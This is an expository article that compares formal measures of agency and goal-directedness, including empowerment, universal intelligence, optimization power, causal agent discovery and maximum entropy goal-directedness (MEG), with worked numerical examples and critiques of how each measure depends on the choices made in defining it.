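In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which measures how much control a system has over what it will sense later. It is the mutual information between the system's actions, A, and its later sensor readings, S, when the system chooses actions in whatever way makes this information largest:

empowerment = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions of A.

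A robot with four moves that lead to four distinguishable places has 2 bits of empowerment. If walls surround it, every move leaves it in the same place and its empowerment is zero. The calculation requires a list of actions, a list of sensor readings and a number of time steps, but no goal. Empowerment depends on what the robot could do, regardless of which moves it makes.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence (2007) measures success instead. An agent acts in an environment, μ, and receives rewards from it. Legg and Hutter add up the agent's expected rewards over all computable environments and give simpler environments more weight:

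Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V is the agent's expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. The measure takes as given both the rewards and the universal computer used to define K.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) report that, according to Legg and Hutter, definitions of intelligence across the cognitive sciences converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But these definitions are informal, and their agreement is much weaker than the proofs that different definitions of computability are equivalent.

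The formula also depends heavily on the choice of computer. If changing the computer shifts an environment's K by 10 bits, the environment's weight changes by a factor of 1,024. Suppose agent A always succeeds in environment X and always fails in Y, agent B does the opposite, and they do equally well everywhere else. A scores higher if the computer needs 20 bits to describe X and 30 to describe Y, and B scores higher if those lengths are swapped. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts which universal computers are allowed.

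### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, defined optimization power in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from best to worst, and a measure of the space of outcomes, which can be a simple count. Optimization power is the negative logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached:

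OP = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

An outcome in the best millionth has an optimization power of about 20 bits. Yudkowsky interprets this number as how surprising such a good outcome would be to someone who believed that nothing was optimizing. A high value is therefore evidence of an optimizer, provided we already know its preferences. If we choose the preferences after seeing the outcome, any sequence of 30 coin tosses has 30 bits of optimization power for someone who wanted exactly that sequence.

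Yudkowsky's safeguard is a compression test. Assuming a mind with certain goals should shorten the description of future events by more than the length added by describing those goals. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it wants to land heads" is no shorter than "it always lands heads".

Optimization power does not depend on how the system found the outcome. Someone who reaches a one-in-a-million outcome on the first attempt gets the same 20 bits as someone who reaches it by trying millions of options at random and keeping the best. A reader of the post objected that the formula omits the number of trials. Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization across many domains.

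### Explanation, robustness and adaptation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. In their toy grid world, an object that ran in circles looked like a device, while one that went straight to a particular zone looked like an agent.

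As a simplified example, suppose a system faces the same eight buttons ten times and presses the same one each time. Assume that a device follows a fixed table of responses, with all tables equally likely, and that an agent wants one of eight outcomes, each equally likely, but presses a random button 10 percent of the time. The ten presses have a probability of 1/8 under the device hypothesis and 0.05 under the agent hypothesis, so the evidence favours a device by 2.5 to 1.

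Suppose someone rewires the buttons to the outcomes before each of ten presses, and the system always finds the button for the same outcome. A device would need the right table entry for all ten arrangements, which has a probability of 1/8¹⁰. The probability under the agent hypothesis is still 0.05, so the evidence favours an agent by about 54 million to 1.

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states into a small set of target states, and still gets there after a disturbance. The definition does not mention agents or utilities. A growing tree qualifies, and so does a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. To apply the definition, one has to specify the starting states, the target states and the disturbances. Flint regards goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimizing systems,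 but this holds only for competent agents, because a beginner at chess tries to win but may hardly ever do so.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their causal models contain ordinary variables, such as a mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables that represent the rules connecting them.

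Whether a system passes can depend on what the model includes. A simple thermostat fails because it keeps switching a heater on in a cold room even if someone has rewired the heater to cool the air. But an engineer who knew about the wiring would have reversed the switch, so the thermostat's behaviour does respond to the change if the model includes its design as well as its operation.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

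MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett's idea but produced a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The user chooses which variables count as decisions and supplies a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each achievable level of expected utility, find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the action's utility and β represents competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.
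2. Choose the β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this policy gives to the system's actions, and subtract the figure for uniform guessing.

For n possible actions, this gives

MEG = max E[log₂ p_β(action)] + log₂ n, over all β.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that chooses between left and right and finds the cheese 80 percent of the time. Its MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit. (They use natural logarithms, which make these values 0.19 and 0.69.)

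Rescaling the utilities provably does not change MEG. MEG is zero if the system acts at random or cannot affect its utility, and highest if the system always takes the uniquely best action. It is equally high if the system always takes the uniquely worst action, because β can be negative. When the goal is unknown, the user supplies a class of utility functions, and MEG is the highest value that any function in the class gives.

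### One choice among eight actions

Suppose a system has eight possible actions, each leading to a different outcome, with utilities from 0 to 7. The system always takes the second-best action, whose outcome has utility 6.

Two of the eight outcomes are at least this good, so optimization power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, illustrates the definition with the same case.

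MEG is highest when β is about 0.68. The predicted probabilities are then 0.493 for the best action, 0.251 for the second best, and 0.256 for the other six combined. MEG is therefore log₂ 0.251 + 3 = 1.01 bits. A higher β would move probability from the second-best action to the best, and a lower β would spread more of it over the worse actions.

If any utility function over the actions is allowed, one can give the chosen action a utility of 1 and the others 0. As β grows, the predicted probability of the chosen action approaches 1, and MEG rises toward log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

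The table shows what each proposal takes as given and what it implies for this system.

| Proposal | Takes as given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Actions, sensor readings, time steps | 3 bits, if the system can sense which outcome occurred |
| Universal intelligence | Rewards, universal computer | No value from a single environment |
| Optimization power | Preference ordering, measure over outcomes | 2 bits |
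| Agents and devices | Inputs, outputs, prior probabilities | Probably a device, if the arrangement never changes |
| Flint's optimizing systems | Starting states, target states, disturbances | Not enough information |
| Kenton's causal test | Causal variables, including mechanisms | Not enough information |
| MEG, stated utilities | Decisions, utility function | 1.01 bits |
| MEG, any utilities over actions | Decisions | 3 bits |

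Applying Flint's and Kenton's definitions requires knowing both which action the system takes and what it would do after a disturbance or a change in what its actions achieve.

### Why the values differ

Optimization power increases with every outcome that the system beat, while MEG depends on how well the utilities predict the exact action. A system that pursued these utilities competently would usually take the best action, so it is hard to use them to predict a system that always takes the second best. With β above zero, the best action is always at least as probable as the second best, so the second best can have a probability of at most 1/2. This limits MEG to 2 bits, the same as the optimization power.

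How close MEG comes to this limit depends on the gaps between utilities. If the two best outcomes have utilities of 99 and 100 and the others stay at 0 to 5, a competent agent would be almost indifferent between the top two, and MEG rises to 1.94 bits. If the second best stays at 6 and the best has a utility of 1,000, MEG falls to 0.17 bits. Random choice would then have an expected utility of about 128, far above the system's 6, so the best-fitting β is negative, as if the system were avoiding utility. Optimization power doesn't depend on these gaps, so it is 2 bits in both cases.

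The stated goal accounts for the difference between 1.01 and 3 bits. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough to fit any behaviour, the best prediction is the system's own policy, and for a single decision

MEG = log₂ n − H(action).

This is the same formula that Reilly and Lloyd use for negentropy. It measures how far the system's behaviour is from random and contains no information about goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that all deterministic policies score the maximum if the goal can refer to the actions themselves, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very insightful. To avoid this problem, they define utilities over other variables, such as the positions an agent reaches.

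The next table compares other ways of choosing among the same eight actions. The optimization power for random choice is an average over the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Optimization power | MEG, stated utilities | MEG, any utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utility 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always utility 6 | 2 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Always utility 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Always utility 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Random choice | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |

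Always taking the worst action has the lowest optimization power and the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues justify the high MEG by saying that consistently bad results are as unlikely to be an accident as consistently good ones. They also mention a signed version of MEG, which is negative for policies that do worse than chance. For the stated utilities, this version ranks the four fixed choices in the same order as optimization power.

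The signed version of MEG still disagrees with optimization power about random choice. Optimization power is higher for random choice than for always taking utility 4, although utility 4 is better than the random average of 3.5. MEG gives the opposite ranking. Both measures use the same utilities and the same eight outcomes here, so the disagreement comes from how they score them. Under optimization power, a random chooser sometimes gets the best outcome, which scores 3 bits, while even the worst outcome scores no less than zero.

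### Tests on a larger problem

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid. An agent walks from one top corner to a goal in the other and has to avoid a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The table gives the scores of optimal policies, in natural-logarithm units of 1.44 bits each, as the researchers enlarged the goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, true reward | MEG, fitted utilities |
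|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They report that MEG for the true reward decreased as the task became easier, and explain that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The first three values fit this explanation, but the score rises slightly for the four-square goal. With fitted utilities the score stays high, because the policy heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if it were pursuing a narrower goal. In theory, if the class of utilities contains the true reward, the fitted score cannot be lower than the true-reward score, but it is lower for the one-square goal. The search for the best utility function may stop too early, so it gives only a lower bound.

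In a second test, the agent made a random move 10 percent of the time. It scored 2.4 with the true reward and 26.1 with fitted utilities. These scores support very different conclusions about whether the agent pursues the assigned goal and whether it pursues any goal at all.

These tests are small. Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become intractable for complicated problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera similarly objected that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in realistic settings, and proposed a different approach for reinforcement learning policies.

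### The search for a better measure of optimization

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were looking for something like Shannon's theory of information. They wanted a measure that takes the gaps between utilities into account but doesn't change when someone rescales the utilities.

One candidate measure replaces the fraction of outcomes with a fraction of utility. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then calculates what share of the expected utility under the default distribution comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The default distribution gives each outcome's probability without the system's intervention. In the eight-action example, with all outcomes equally likely by default, this share is 13/28, so the score is 1.11 bits.

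This candidate depends too much on the worst outcome, even an impossible one. Adding an outcome with zero probability and a utility of −1,000 makes the share 2,013/8,028 and raises the score to almost exactly 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that adding such an outcome with a huge negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low, but the change is in the opposite direction. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes become relatively smaller, until the formula in effect counts them as Yudkowsky's does.

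They also examined a result by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into probabilities proportional to 2ᵘ. Maximizing expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome with a code designed for those probabilities. But this equates one unit of utility with one bit. In the example, taking the second-best action instead of the best adds 1 bit to that average, or 2 bits if someone doubles all the utilities, although doubling them changes no preference.

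A short proof shows why a better measure is hard to find. Suppose the score must meet six requirements:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number does not affect it.
- Adding a constant to all the utilities does not affect it.
- It is zero if expected utility stays at its default level.
- It rises whenever expected utility rises.
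- The score for a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores.

The averaging requirement means that each outcome has a fixed score and the measure is the expected score. Because the measure rises with expected utility, ranking all gambles by expected score must give the same order as ranking them by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. Any measure that meets all six requirements is therefore expected utility, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. One such measure is the gain over chance divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities, which is 2.5/7, or 0.36, in the example.

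### An equivalence between two definitions

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the averaging requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve at least the same expected utility, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the default distribution from the changed one. For the second-best action, this is 1.07 bits.

If we swap the two distributions in Garrabrant's formula and treat all actions as equally likely by default, the result is exactly MEG for any single decision that does better than chance. Of all the distributions with a given expected utility, the one closest to uniform by this swapped divergence gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βu), and MEG uses the same distribution. The logarithm of exp(βu) is βu, so the average in the formula for MEG depends on the system's policy only through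 its expected utility. MEG and the swapped divergence therefore both equal log₂ n minus the entropy of this distribution, where n is the number of actions.

This is a small case of convergence, because Garrabrant started from how much an action disturbs the world, while MacDermott and colleagues started from how well a goal predicts behaviour. It is weak evidence, however, because MacDermott had analysed Garrabrant's proposal before he developed MEG, and because swapping the distributions can greatly change the result. For a system that always takes the best action, Garrabrant's measure is infinite and MEG is 3 bits.

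The equivalence means that MEG for a known utility function is expected utility on a different scale. A system that tosses a coin between the actions with utilities 7 and 5 has the same expected utility as one that always takes 6, and the same MEG, 1.01 bits. The coin-tossing system has a higher average optimization power, at 2.21 bits compared with 2. For a fixed decision problem, expected utility ranks policies that do better than chance in the same order as MEG. MEG adds a scale in bits and, when the goal is unknown, a way to compare possible goals.

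### The default distribution

Comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raise a more basic problem, which is how to choose the default distribution. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should count as more optimization in the desert. Counting all outcomes equally misses this difference, which a realistic default distribution would reflect. But one commenter argues that finding the right distribution is the entire problem, because it already requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

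Another commenter objected that optimization power seems to disappear as an observer learns more. Someone who knows exactly how a chess program works is not surprised when it wins. Defenders of the measure replied that surprise should be measured for someone who assumes there is no optimizer. This answers the objection, but one still has to decide what would happen without the optimizer. A chess program's optimization power differs depending on whether it is compared with random legal moves, a beginner or no player at all.

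### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They use a common definition under which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a separate commitment:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For a learning program with a neural network, one can include the whole network or only its last few layers. Important quantities, such as which policy is best, can depend on this choice.
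- **Source of action.** A wrecking ball knocks down a wall, so the wall does not seem to be the source of its own fall. But the causal test in *Discovering Agents* can identify an agent with one choice of variables and no agent with another, and Kenton and colleagues themselves call its results relative to a frame.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
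- **Adaptation.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive. It is also a fixed rule, because it always gives the same response to the same input.

Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a reference frame. They conclude that a system has agency only relative to such a frame, and they describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof.

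The examples show that judgements about agency require choices, but not that all choices are equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could select frames by their power to predict or explain. If one frame predicted a system much better than the others, choosing it would not be arbitrary. The boundary example is also weaker evidence about agency than the others, because a person with a stick and a person without one are different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their case also rests on the other three conditions.

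The comparison with reference frames in physics is also incomplete. Physicists have exact rules for converting a train's speed from one observer's frame to another, but nobody has a comparable rule for agency. Calling agency frame-dependent therefore mainly means that the answer depends on choices, without specifying how.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that goal-directedness is a matter of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective quantity.

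### Frames and macroscopic states

Thermodynamic depth has a similar problem, because its value depends on how an observer groups a system's states. The choice of variables can change MEG just as drastically. In the eight-action example, MEG is 3 bits if the goal can be any function of the system's own actions, and zero if the goal concerns something the actions cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

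Crutchfield and Shalizi removed this freedom by using causal states, which are unique for a given set of observations. Dennett's criterion could do the same for agency, because it also selects a description by how well it predicts.

But Dennett's criterion for agency is less likely to give a unique answer than the criterion for causal states. Causal states are the smallest set of states that predicts as well as possible, however hard the prediction is to compute. Attributing goals is useful mainly to observers who cannot compute everything. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to people, because it could model their brains as machines. The same person could then count as an agent to a neighbour but not to that mind. A definition of agency based on prediction would therefore have to specify the observer's computing power, as epiplexity does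 when it measures structure.

### Different questions or an unclear concept

One response to the disagreement is that the proposals answer different questions. An engineer who wants a robot to keep its options open can use empowerment. Someone who wonders whether anything aimed at a surprisingly good outcome can use optimization power. MEG measures how well a suspected goal predicts a system's behaviour, and the causal test checks whether the system would respond if its actions had different effects. On this view, a system can have high empowerment and low MEG because it can have many options without using them to pursue a goal.

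The view that these measures answer different questions fits empowerment best, because empowerment is not meant to measure goals. It fits less well when proposals share an aim. *Agents and Devices*, *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* all claim to formalize Dennett's idea, yet they can disagree about the same system. MacDermott and colleagues show that the causal test from *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in their mouse example only if the model labels some variables as mechanisms, though they consider the models with and without these labels essentially the same. MEG, the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, does not depend on the labels.

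Researchers who knew the earlier definitions well still found reasons to replace them, so separate research communities cannot explain the disagreement either. Legg worked on both universal intelligence and *Agents and Devices*. MacDermott and Tom Everitt co-wrote both *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and Jonathan Richens co-wrote both *Discovering Agents* and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

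The other response is that nobody yet understands the concept well enough to measure it. Writers on AI safety have expected at least five things of a goal-directed system:

1. Its goal is not just any utility function that fits its behaviour.
2. Attributing the goal to it improves predictions.
3. It adapts when circumstances change.
4. It considers distant consequences.
5. It pursues the goal efficiently.

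None of the seven proposals tests for all five. MEG measures how much a goal improves predictions, but only in situations the system usually encounters, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings.

MEG also conflicts with the expectation about distant consequences. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects a distant target only through some intermediate variables, MEG is at least as high for those variables as for the target. A system that pursues a result next week can therefore look at least as goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow. They regard this as useful because an observer need not wait until next week for evidence. But the observer cannot tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the system plans for next week or cares only about tomorrow.

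Optimization power and MEG measure the same feature, since both use a known goal to assess how far results exceed chance, but they rank random choice and the utility-4 policy in opposite orders. Their disagreement makes one possible reply less convincing, namely that the five expectations describe several properties and a single number should not try to cover them all. Wiesner and Ladyman use similar reasoning when they divide complexity into features.

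Studying a system's internal workings might provide evidence that isn't available from its behaviour. If researchers could work out the algorithm that a neural network has learned, they might find which variables it tries to control and check whether a behavioural measure identifies the same ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such a method could distinguish a system's real goal from another goal that predicts the same behaviour, but in 2024 they considered the necessary techniques still in their infancy.
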